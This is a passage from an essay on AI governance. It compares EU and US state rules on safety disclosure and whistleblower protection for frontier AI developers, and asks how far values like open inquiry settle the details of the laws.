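| EU code of practice | Developers of the riskiest models send a safety plan and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where these would help to reduce the risk | Companies promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the Act's own rules on these models since August 2026 |

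Congress could still override the state laws. One federal bill originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure and incident reporting, but its co-author Lori Trahan proposed in November letting states keep stronger rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. Hashim and colleagues found in early December that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Other safeguards depend on AI companies' goodwill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the September agreement on safety audits, which the heads of the largest companies signed with President Trump, is voluntary.

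The general duty to disclose nearly follows from open inquiry, since critics need evidence that the companies hold. The argument also requires that outsiders cannot get the evidence elsewhere, which hardly anyone disputes, and that the public's need to know about a possible disaster matters more than a company's wish for secrecy, which few people would deny when many lives are at stake. A supporter of free release and a supporter of a ban could both accept these premises, so they are much less controversial than the ones in the table of policies.

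Protecting whistleblowers follows about as directly, but the laws give staff less freedom to speak than open inquiry would suggest. SB 53 protects an employee who goes to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not one who goes to a newspaper. EU whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Mill would probably have preferred the European rule, but a legislator worried about information hazards might prefer California's, because an employee who goes to the press may reveal a dangerous method along with the danger.

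The values do even less to determine the details. Open inquiry and fallibilism don't explain why a company should have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or why companies in Europe send full reports to officials while California relies more on publication. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to adopt both disclosure and protection for whistleblowers, but expressly declined to argue for or against any bill. A legislator could have accepted all their principles and still voted against SB 53 because she thought $500 million was the wrong threshold.
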